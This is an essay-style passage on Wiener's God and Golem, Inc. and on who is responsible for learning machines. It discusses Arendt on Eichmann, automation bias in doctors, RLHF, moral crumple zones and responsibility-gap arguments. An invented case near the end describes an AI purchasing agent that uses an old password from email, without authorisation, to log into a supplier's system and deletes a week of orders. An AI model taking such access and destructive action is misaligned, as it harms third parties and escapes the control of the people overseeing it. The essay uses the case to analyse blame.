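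Free will may not be enough to clear even God of blame. In the late seventeenth century the philosopher Pierre Bayle compared God to a mother who lets her daughters go to a ball, knowing for certain that they will give in to seduction there, and who thinks she has done her duty by urging them to be good. The daughters choose freely, but we would still think badly of the mother. A believer can reply that God has reasons for permitting evil that no mother could have, but an engineer cannot claim such reasons for himself.

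Wiener's limited God would have a different defence. Since he might lose his game with the Devil, he presumably did not know how his creature would turn out. He would be more like an engineer than Bayle's mother, and would have to explain why he took the risk.

In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an article for The Conversation, Danks and Kirby (2024) apply the medieval debate to machines. They imagine a self-driving taxi that parks itself between fares to reduce congestion, then hits a pedestrian on its way to collect a passenger. In the medieval view they describe, a person's intellect works out what is rational to do, and the will chooses freely among the possibilities that remain. On a rainy day, my intellect determines that I should take an umbrella, and my will picks the red one over the blue one. On this view, I am more responsible for an action the more my will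 contributes to it, and not responsible at all if my intellect leaves only one possible action.

Danks and Kirby suggest that developers supply a machine's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and how it can respond. On this view, if the developers wrote an explicit rule for crosswalks and the taxi followed it, the developers are responsible. If the paint on the crosswalk was unusual, or the taxi had learned something the developers did not expect, its act came mainly from its "will", and the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby say they disagree about what would follow, such as whether the company should pay.

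But the taxi's "will" is only what its developers failed to foresee. In the medieval account the will chooses freely, and an unforeseen act need not be free. Samuel did not foresee his program's moves, but nobody thinks the program could have decided to lose. Danks and Kirby say earlier in the article that it seems odd to judge a machine that had no choice, and that self-driving taxis almost certainly can't shape their own values. Their rule would also reward carelessness. A developer who thought hard about crosswalks and wrote a rule for them would be responsible for how the taxi behaves there, while one who never considered them could blame the taxi.

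Another medieval idea fits present machines better. In *AI meets theology*, an interview from Christ Church, Oxford, the theologian Andrew Davison describes his work on how one thing acts through another, which for Aquinas includes the use of a tool. An axe has a sharp edge, but it builds a bench only because a carpenter is using it, so we credit the carpenter with the bench. A taxi that drives around with nobody in it is harder to classify as a tool, and the rabbis had a similar difficulty with a loaded donkey. But a maker who blames his machine has to say whether it is a tool or a free agent. If it is a tool, the people acting through it are responsible for what it does. If it is a free agent, they knowingly released one whose character they did not understand, and they have to answer for releasing it.

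Eichmann's plea that he was an instrument fails because, unlike a machine, he could understand his orders and refuse them.

### Does sharing a decision dilute it?

A free agent's guilt need not reduce anyone else's, because blame does not have to add up to a fixed total the way a sum of money divided by a court does. If a prison guard lets a known murderer escape and the murderer kills again, the murderer is fully responsible for the killing and the guard is still responsible for the escape.

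The firing squad shows why a maker cannot hand responsibility to the machine. With one blank among six rifles, each man has a five-in-six chance of having fired a live round, which gives him little comfort. He would not be much better placed with five blanks and one live round, because all six men would still know the same things and make the same choice to fire, and those with blanks would merely have better luck. The doubt gives no comfort to the officer who ordered the execution and arranged for the men not to know who had a live round.

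The judges who tried Eichmann in Jerusalem had to assign responsibility for a crime that thousands of people shared. Eichmann claimed that the Nazi state was divided into people who gave orders and bore all the responsibility, and people who received orders and bore none. The judges answered that everyone below Hitler both gave and received orders, and that an order becomes more detailed at each level it passes through. They rejected his plea of superior orders because the orders were manifestly illegal. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) quotes with approval their finding that a person's responsibility usually increases with his distance from whoever does the killing.

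That principle applies only in part to people who make machines. The judges were speaking of organisers who knew that their work ended in murder, whereas most makers intend no harm. But the part about distance still applies, so a maker cannot excuse himself by pointing out that a customer, or a customer's customer, was closer to the accident. He may have had more control than they did, since one decision about a criterion affects every copy of the machine.

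The political theorist Hannah Arendt had covered Eichmann's trial for *The New Yorker*. Her book came out a few months before Wiener dated his preface, but he does not mention it. In a postscript to a later edition, she discusses the defence's claim that Eichmann was only a tiny cog in a machine. She grants that bureaucracy, which she calls "the rule of Nobody", does turn people into cogs, but she says that in court every cog becomes a human being again. She compares someone who says that anybody else in his position would have done the same to a criminal who points to crime statistics and says he only did what was to be expected.

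She goes further in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, an essay that The Montréal Review reprinted in 2023. If a defendant says that the system did it and he was only a cog, the court asks why he became a cog or went on being one. The system is a circumstance, like a thief's poverty, that may lessen his guilt but does not remove it. This supports the second premise of Wiener's argument when an engineer objects that a rival would have built the machine anyway. The engineer may be right, and his refusal might have achieved little, but he still built it.

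Arendt also observes that a defendant who wants to shift responsibility must name other people, who then become possible defendants themselves. Blaming a superior is a bad excuse, but it gives the court somebody to question, while blaming a machine does not unless the court asks who made it and who put it to work. She thought collective guilt had the same effect as blaming a machine, because "where all are guilty, no one is".

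Wiener had used the same image in 1954. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because whatever serves as an element in a machine is an element in the machine. He meant this as a protest, but Eichmann's lawyer could have used it in his client's defence. Arendt avoids this difficulty by allowing a political scientist to describe a clerk as a cog when explaining how the system works, but not allowing someone judging the clerk to do so.

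Arendt and Wiener disagree about motives. The person Wiener describes understands enough about what he is doing to want to shift the blame. Arendt wrote that Eichmann "never realized what he was doing", and she attributed this to thoughtlessness, not stupidity. The judges found that he acted from conviction and hatred, which fits neither Wiener's description nor Arendt's. Even if Arendt was wrong about Eichmann, she may have described something common. An official who approves whatever appears on his screen may never realize that he has any responsibility to evade. Wiener's demand that people think before they set a machine going would mean something to him, though a warning against evasion would not.

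### The company that pays £200

In Part V, the dead son's employer in Wiener's retelling of "The Monkey's Paw" also avoids responsibility, offering its sympathy and £200 "without recognizing any responsibility in the matter". Wiener leaves out two details of Jacobs's story that suit his argument. The son died because he was caught in the machinery, and the man who brings the news begs the parents to understand that he is only the firm's servant and is obeying orders.

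The company compensates the family, but it does not explain why the machinery caught their son, admit a fault or promise to change anything. The parents cannot find out whether the machine was badly guarded. Wiener does not comment on this. He uses the visit to show how the wish comes true, and the moral he draws is about literal-mindedness.

The "Inc." in the title could refer to the company as another artificial creature, like the golem. In American usage "Inc." marks a corporation, a legal person that can own property and owe debts separately from its shareholders, who normally lose no more than they invested. On this reading, lawyers bring the corporation to life with words, as the rabbi did the golem, and it takes on responsibilities its owners would prefer not to have. *The Human Use of Human Beings* gives this reading some support. Wiener counts bureaus, armies and corporations there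 among the "machines of flesh and blood", and he finds the genie that stands for a whole corporation as fearsome as the one in the bottle.

But this is an interpretation. Wiener does not mention corporations or their liability when he explains his title in Part VIII. A simpler source for the "Inc." is the passage in Part V about a computing-machine company that protects a modern sorcerer, where the company serves as a patron rather than a means of avoiding liability.

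The comparison between corporations and machines is also imperfect, because a corporation has managers who can explain its decisions, money to pay for the damage and the power to change its rules. Jacobs's firm could at least have looked into why its machinery caught the son, and told his parents what it found.

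## Which decisions did Wiener want people to keep?

Wiener wanted people to keep the decisions that depend on human judgement nobody can reduce to rules, such as whether a translation is good or what is wrong with a patient. He was happy for machines to do much of the work leading up to them. His policy in Part VI of *God and Golem, Inc.*, adapted from the Gospel's advice about Caesar, was to "render unto man the things which are man's" and give the computer what belongs to it.

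### Speed and vague ideas

A machine is faster than a person, and more uniform if its designers have done their job well. Wiener reckoned that a digital computer could do in a day what took a team of human calculators a year, with few blunders. On the human side he put the brain's much greater complexity. By his figures a neuron took up about a millionth of a cubic millimetre, and the smallest transistor about one cubic millimetre. The transistor was therefore about 100 times as wide, and a computer with one transistor for every neuron would fill a sphere some 30 feet across. (Engineers now fit billions of transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, so this argument no longer works.)

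Wiener thought the brain's chief advantage was that it could handle "vague ideas, as yet imperfectly defined". He wrote that poets, novelists and painters work well with material that a computer would have to reject as formless. He therefore asked for a study of people and machines working together, with no bias for or against machines, and believed that one had already begun.

### The artificial hand

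Wiener belonged to a group that worked on artificial limbs. When a man loses a hand at the wrist, most of the muscles that moved his fingers survive in the forearm. They still contract when he tries to close the missing hand, and each contraction produces a small electrical signal. Electrodes pick up the signal, transistor circuits amplify it, and battery-powered motors move an artificial hand. The man sends the same nervous command as before, so he has less to learn. Wiener reported that Russian engineers had built such hands and that some amputees had gone back to work with them.

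Wiener proposed replacing the sense of touch with pressure gauges in the artificial fingers, which would drive vibrators against the skin of the stump. The wearer would learn to feel the vibration as touch and could loosen his grip before he broke an egg. Wiener added that people also build prostheses for parts they never had. A ship's propeller, for example, does the work of a dolphin's flukes.

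Nobody has to define a good grip for an artificial hand, because the wearer judges the grip from moment to moment. Machine translation is harder, because the person who needs a translation usually can't tell whether it is right.

### The translator as schoolteacher

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had too few translators to follow what the other was saying, and both were exploring machine translation. Wiener thought no existing device deserved trust when momentous issues depended on it. A machine might learn to do better, but it would need a criterion for a good translation. The usual criterion is that readers of the translation should get the same impression as readers of the original. He didn't expect linguists to turn that into formal rules in the foreseeable future.

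He did suggest a partial test. One machine translates an English text into Danish, an independent machine translates it back, and someone who knows English checks that the result is recognisably equivalent to the original. He called passing this test necessary but not sufficient. It isn't sufficient because both machines can make the same mistake. The first might translate "eventually" in "The army will eventually withdraw" as *eventuelt*, a Danish word that looks similar but means "possibly". If the second makes the same mistake in reverse, the English comes back perfect, but Danish readers learn only that the army might withdraw. Using independent machines makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Passing isn't strictly necessary either, because a bad second machine can garble a good Danish version.

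Wiener's remedy was to add an expert translator, who would teach the machine by exercises as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The translator could also step in earlier, when the machine had produced several grammatical versions of a sentence, and choose the one that best fitted the sense. Wiener thought the machine might eventually learn enough to work alone, with an occasional refresher course. But he wrote that the office would still need a linguist whose judgement people could trust, and that helping this linguist get through more work was "the best that we can hope" for.

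### How developers teach language models

Developers now do something similar with language models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model to give every answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

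1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. This second model then serves as the grader in reinforcement learning.

This is like Wiener's scheme in the way that mattered most to him. The developers use people who can recognise a good answer because nobody can write down what makes one good. These people also choose among drafts, as his translator would.

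Unlike Wiener's pupil, which learned to translate from its teacher, a language model has already learned most of what it knows from a huge quantity of text before anyone grades its answers. Wiener's critic approved the translations that people would use, but the people who grade a language model see only a sample of its output, and a model of their preferences then replaces them. Direct Quality Optimization, a method described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses an existing model of translation quality in place of human preferences. Its developers reported improvements in every language of a multilingual system, even when they applied the method to only some of the languages, and confirmed this with human judges.

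An automatic measure of translation quality can favour the wrong system. Some systems produce many drafts and pick the one that such a measure scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked systems by automatic measures, but warned that the ranking might be biased towards systems of this kind, and that human evaluation was more reliable and would replace it.

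Wiener's estimate of how well machines could translate is out of date. The organisers of WMT (2025), an annual conference that tests translation systems, described the quality of general translation as nearly human, at least for languages with plenty of text to learn from. Any reference translations supplied for a WMT (2026) task on predicting translation quality were machine output that people had corrected, or that software had selected and reviewed. Machines can also now handle vague ideas that a computer of 1964 would have rejected as formless. The organisers of the main translation task at WMT (2026) planned to test whether systems could keep a formal or informal voice and reproduce emotional spellings such as "yuhuuuuuu".

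His caution about momentous issues has held up better. In 2025 the conference's organisers considered translation far from solved in specialised fields such as law and finance, where exact terms matter. In a call for harder tests, they also warned that a fluent mistranslation among seemingly perfect translations "may be seriously misleading" (WMT, 2025). Such a mistake is harder to notice than the clumsy ones of Wiener's day, so people need to check translations more attentively as the machines improve.

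### Why the criterion has to change

Wiener thought that what he had said about translation applied at least as strongly to medicine. A machine could pick out things for the doctor to consider, but it did not need to finish the diagnosis without him. A "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause much ill health and many deaths.

The word "permanent" is as important here as "closed". Wiener argued that people have to keep adapting a machine to its conditions, because no generation is wise enough to settle the matter for later ones. His hardest example, in Part V, is about doctors who could prolong life indefinitely. They would have to decide when to stop in almost every case, and patients might come to see each doctor as their eventual executioner. Doctors could no longer rely on the old rule of fighting death wherever possible, and a machine built to follow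 that rule would not help them.

Wiener applied the same argument to society. A living body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady, which physiologists call homeostasis, and a society also has ways of keeping itself stable. But such mechanisms can maintain a setting that is no longer useful, as when a thermostat keeps a house at 70 degrees after the family has moved out. Wiener made this complaint about both rigid Marxism and rigid free enterprise, in his Moscow article and again in Part VI. He called his own position "antirigidity" and denied that anyone could cure one fixed pattern by replacing it with its opposite.

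A machine can learn only if its criterion stays fixed for a while, which is why nobody could learn the Queen's croquet in *Alice*. Wiener suggested reassessing the social role of science "every generation or so", but he didn't explain who should revise a machine's criterion, or how they would know when it needed revising.

A criterion can also be wrong from the start. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an audit of a program that chose American patients for extra care. The program estimated how ill patients were from how much their care had cost. Hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program chose Black patients too rarely. In a simulation, the auditors replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, and the share of chosen patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who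 looked at one patient's score at a time would have had little chance of noticing the fault.

### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Wiener warned that machines would help us only if we met "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". Checking a machine's work is one of these demands, but a doctor working with an AI doesn't always do better than the AI alone. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those who couldn't had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but it didn't show that doctors and AI together did better than the AI alone.

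A doctor who improves on a mediocre machine's results may make a very good machine's results worse. Suppose a machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and the doctor catches half of its 100 errors. He improves the result only if he wrongly overrules the machine in fewer than 50 of the other 900 cases. If the machine is right in 990 cases, the same doctor catches five errors, and he improves the result only if he wrongly overrules it in fewer than five of the other 990. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, though some are worse than others.

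Doctors also follow bad advice from machines, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

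| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done unaided. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* makes that comparison. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the median reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the tool. When the tool raised a false alarm, however, the readers were more likely to clear the image correctly than they had been alone.

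Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half of them could consult ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions, and they averaged 84.9%. The others, whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases, averaged 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the physicians might have done even worse without the course.

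Wiener attributed part of machines' appeal to their "presumed objectivity". That may not be the main reason people follow their advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

These studies planted far more errors than doctors would meet in practice. In a trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting its error. Doctors can also trust an AI too much even when it greatly improves their accuracy overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered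 questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right, the AI was wrong, and its sources seemed to support it, the physician dropped the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When the sources seemed to give the AI's wrong answer no support, physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases.

### The moral crumple zone

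A person who supervises a machine may also end up taking the blame when it goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares an operator who is blamed for the failure of a system he barely controls to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the reputation of the machine and of the people who built and run it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from another gauge that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made it worse, but other people had designed the control room,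 and managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired to keep the reactor running.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers watching it fly. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Many news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. The autopilot had met its certification standard, which required it only to give the pilots a set time to take over.

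Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already had months to trace the fault. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how common it is. But they do show a weakness in Wiener's remedy. His gadget worshiper wanted to push responsibility onto a machine, but a company can also push it onto the person it has put beside the machine, and then cite that person as proof that a human being was in charge.

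### When supervision works

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these people never had a fair chance to supervise. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the supervisor must be able to change the outcome, understand the situation, control his attention and actions, and want to do the job properly. The operators at Three Mile Island could change the outcome but didn't know what was happening. The pilots of Flight 447 had the information they needed, but they had little time and many alarms were sounding.

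Time matters because checking takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when mentally overloaded. Better information can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was and a traffic-light warning for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the warning came from three other AI models, so machines did part of the critic's job.

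In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had a choice. Someone who can only sign off on a decision may therefore be blamed publicly without having felt responsible at the time.

The best evidence for mixed systems comes from breast screening in Sweden. Sánchez describes a trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more here than in open-ended diagnosis because a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot, whereas checking a whole diagnosis means repeating much of the reasoning. Nobody has tested that explanation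 directly.

A supervisor cannot see some faults even under good conditions. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before outsiders checked it across 38,455 hospital stays. They found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could easily miss this pattern. They may also lose the skill they need to judge a machine's work, and Wiener planned refresher courses only for the machine. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced endoscopists found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% of unaided examinations afterwards, though other changes over those months could explain the drop.

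### A game without experts

Wiener believed that machines with a human expert to judge their output had far more uses than fully mechanical ones. He ended Part VI with an exception, writing that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts." A translator can correct a machine because he has seen many good and bad translations. Without past nuclear wars to learn from, nobody can give a war machine reliable training exercises or judge its answers.

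An officer reviewing such a machine's advice might have only minutes to decide, no way to check the sensors behind it, and orders that left him little choice. His presence would do little to make the decision a human one. Wiener doesn't say who should decide instead, and his remark counts against human strategists as well as machines. People can still decide, long before any alarm, whether to build a system that requires an officer to answer within minutes.

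## Does a machine's unpredictability excuse its maker?

Wiener thought a learning machine's unpredictability was a reason for its maker to take more care. Fifty years after he compared such a machine to a genie, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), treated that unpredictability as a reason not to blame the maker. Philosophers took the term "responsibility gap" from his title and use it for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

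### Candles and elevators

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. A manufacturer tells buyers, usually in a manual, what the machine will do, and whoever operates it as described accepts responsibility for the results. Candles come without a manual, but everyone knows how they burn, so a man who burns his house down with one is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Matthias thinks the blame is fair in each case because it falls on whoever had control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among actions.

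Sometimes nobody has control of a machine. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society as a whole bears the loss.

He then turns to elevators that learn. In an office tower with 90 floors and 16 elevators, the control program has to adapt to changing traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep idle elevators waiting there, then stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since delivery, and may even have a proof that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum. But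 the manufacturer could not have used that proof to predict this delay.

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if he had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A machine that keeps learning after delivery acts partly on what it has learned since, and its maker cannot fully check or predict this.
3. Its operator cannot predict it either, and often cannot supervise it, because the machine has more information than he does or works too fast.
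4. So it is unfair to blame either of them for what the machine did.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. So there will be more and more harms for which it is unfair to blame anybody.

Wiener would have accepted what Matthias says about prediction and supervision. He had made both points himself, using Samuel's checkers program and machines that work too fast for their operators. Matthias also writes that programmers are turning from coders into creators of "software organisms", a phrase that would fit easily into *God and Golem, Inc.*

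### The step they disagree about

Wiener and Matthias disagree about the first step because Matthias asks whether the maker controlled what the machine did at the time, while Wiener asked whether the maker chose to release a machine that nobody could predict. A maker does control that choice. The manufacturer could not foresee the executive's wait, but he knew that an elevator that learns by trial and error would eventually keep somebody waiting.

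Matthias addresses this objection in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. But he calls this "a different point", and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that society cannot do without these machines. A maker may do nothing wrong by supplying them if that claim is true, but otherwise he has to answer for it.

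The claim is doubtful for some of Matthias's own examples. An office tower could run its elevators on a fixed program, and people would wait a little longer. He also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that discovers galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child, but nobody needs a toy that experiments with its gait around children.

The claim is much more convincing for a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. The programmer has designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, even though this causes more false alarms, and patients might otherwise get no diagnosis at all. But this programmer has a good reason for taking the risk and has tried to reduce it, so he is not necessarily to blame under Wiener's argument either. The machine's unpredictability alone does not determine whether its maker is to blame in any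 of the three examples.

Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He argues that even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. Such a figure doesn't determine who is to blame for one long wait, but a maker can know it before deciding whether to sell the elevators.

Wiener was afraid that people would escape blame they deserved, while Matthias was afraid that people would be blamed unfairly. Both have happened when operators took the blame for systems they barely controlled.

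### Who deleted the orders?

An invented case makes the disagreement easier to judge. A developer trains an AI agent, and a software company builds it into a purchasing assistant. An employee of a retailer that uses the assistant asks it for the latest prices from every supplier, but one supplier's website is down. The agent finds an old password in the retailer's email and, though nobody told it to, logs in to the supplier's system to get the prices. While trying to repair the fault, it deletes a week of orders.

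By Matthias's argument this is a responsibility gap, because none of the parties (the developer, the software company, the retailer and the employee) could have predicted it. But suppose the developer's tests had shown that the agent used access nobody had given it in one task out of 2,000, and that the retailer runs 500 tasks a day. The retailer should then expect this to happen about once every four days. Nobody could have predicted which supplier would be involved or on what day, but a retailer that knew the figure and still let the agent read old emails was knowingly putting other people's systems at risk. If the developer had kept the figure to itself, some of the blame would shift from the retailer to the developer. If the developer had never run such tests, it would have to explain why not.

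Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar view of people who know they cannot predict a system. They say it can be reasonable to blame a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission, or a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road. Such people "could and should have known better". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less say in these decisions. In the invented case, that doubt would be a stronger defence for the developer's engineers than for its directors.

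They also argue that there are at least four gaps, of which Matthias described only one.

| Gap | What is missing | In the case of the deleted orders |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | Each party reasonably relied on another's checks |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions and reasons | The employee cannot tell the supplier how her request led to a deletion |
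| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | This gap would open if the retailer were a public agency and its contractor kept the agent's workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who see that preventing harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | The engineers looked only at how many purchases the agent completed |

The gap in public accountability already exists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

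Closing one gap can leave the others open. Insurance might repay the supplier without anyone learning what went wrong. A full record of the agent's actions might explain the deletion even if nobody had tried to prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technique or law will be enough. They add that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before learning machines did. Wiener was mainly concerned with active responsibility, because he wanted people to think hard before they set a machine going. He wrote much less about what they owe to the people it has harmed.

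Their own remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. First, the whole system, including the people in it, must respond to the reasons of the people who matter. Second, for every important action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, know that they may have to answer for it, and be able to live up to that role. The retailer could meet the second condition by putting a manager in charge who has read the test results and can withdraw the agent's access.

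### Do people leave the gap open?

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Johnson separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one. People can decide to use machines that nobody can understand or control without also deciding to accept that nobody is responsible for them.

Johnson is mainly concerned with accountability, which she treats as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify what it did, and another can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. People create these relationships through laws, professional codes and shared expectations, and no feature of a machine can determine them. Machines beyond anyone's control are not inevitable either, because funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. If a gap appears, it will be because some people pushed for it and others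 accepted it. One good reason to keep people answerable, in her view, is that it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks gaps are inevitable. The supplier whose orders disappeared has nobody to question only if the developer, the retailer and the authorities have failed to make someone answerable. But Johnson says that those who foresee a gap do not claim that current machines are autonomous enough to create one, whereas Matthias wrote about machines "already in use". More seriously, Matthias was asking about fairness. A society could close the gap unjustly by making the retailer's employee answer for everything the agent does.

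Other writers dispute that responsibility requires control. Johnson reports that Santoro and colleagues pointed to strict liability, under which people pay for some harms they could not control. Nagenborg and colleagues held that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's profession. Strict liability establishes who should pay, but not that they did anything wrong. The argument from professional duty is closer to Wiener's, because engineers choose their work knowing what it involves.

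Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a responsibility gap. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap whether or not we can trace what a machine did to some person. If we can, we can hold that person responsible. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody take the blame.

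The second half of this argument is awkward for Matthias, because he had already accepted that nobody was to blame for the lost vehicle on Mars. He needs to explain why the executive's long wait is a gap and not just another accident. His best answer is that such cases are multiplying because people keep building the machines that cause them. But Tigard's argument doesn't fully answer the supplier. Even if she accepts that nobody deserves blame, she can still want an explanation, her money and some assurance that it won't happen again.

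Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, would accept more accidents for which nobody is to blame, provided that the makers of AI kept the risk as low as the technology allowed, both in total and for each person exposed to it. They compare such accidents to bridge collapses, which people accept when everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for systems whose behaviour depends on so many parties, and that the decision should not be left to engineers, who may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect.

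More recent work has moved further from Matthias. Kiener (2025) accepts that responsibility for AI is a serious problem but argues that the problem is abundance, with many people responsible for the same harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. Abundance fits the case of the deleted orders well, because the developer, the software company and the retailer each made a choice that contributed. But the supplier could still end up without an answer if each of the three sends her to the other two.

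### A bomber and a doctor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow agreed with Matthias that learning machines create a responsibility gap, but concluded that armies should not use them. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes the main case from his 2007 article. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken its target. Sparrow argues that it would be wrong to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he says that the more autonomous a system is, the more it can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged.

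Sparrow therefore accepts most of Matthias's steps but not the claim that we cannot do without the machines. This brings him close to Wiener in practice, but it creates a difficulty for his argument. If it is wrong to use such a weapon, a commander who uses it is to blame at least for that. Sparrow could reply that this is not enough, because using a forbidden weapon is a lesser offence than massacring men who have surrendered, and the families of the dead would want somebody to answer for the massacre.

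Danaher, by contrast, thinks that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. He imagines a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 50 and the other 80. Whatever she does, she fails someone she had a duty to save, and even a good argument for her choice will not remove the feeling that she did wrong. Danaher describes three ways in which people cope with such choices. They persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, leave the choice to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Leaving it to another person burdens that person. Leaving it to a machine could reduce the burden, presumably because the machine would not suffer from choosing, but only if we accept that nobody is responsible for the result. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and he warns that some machines make tragic choices harder.

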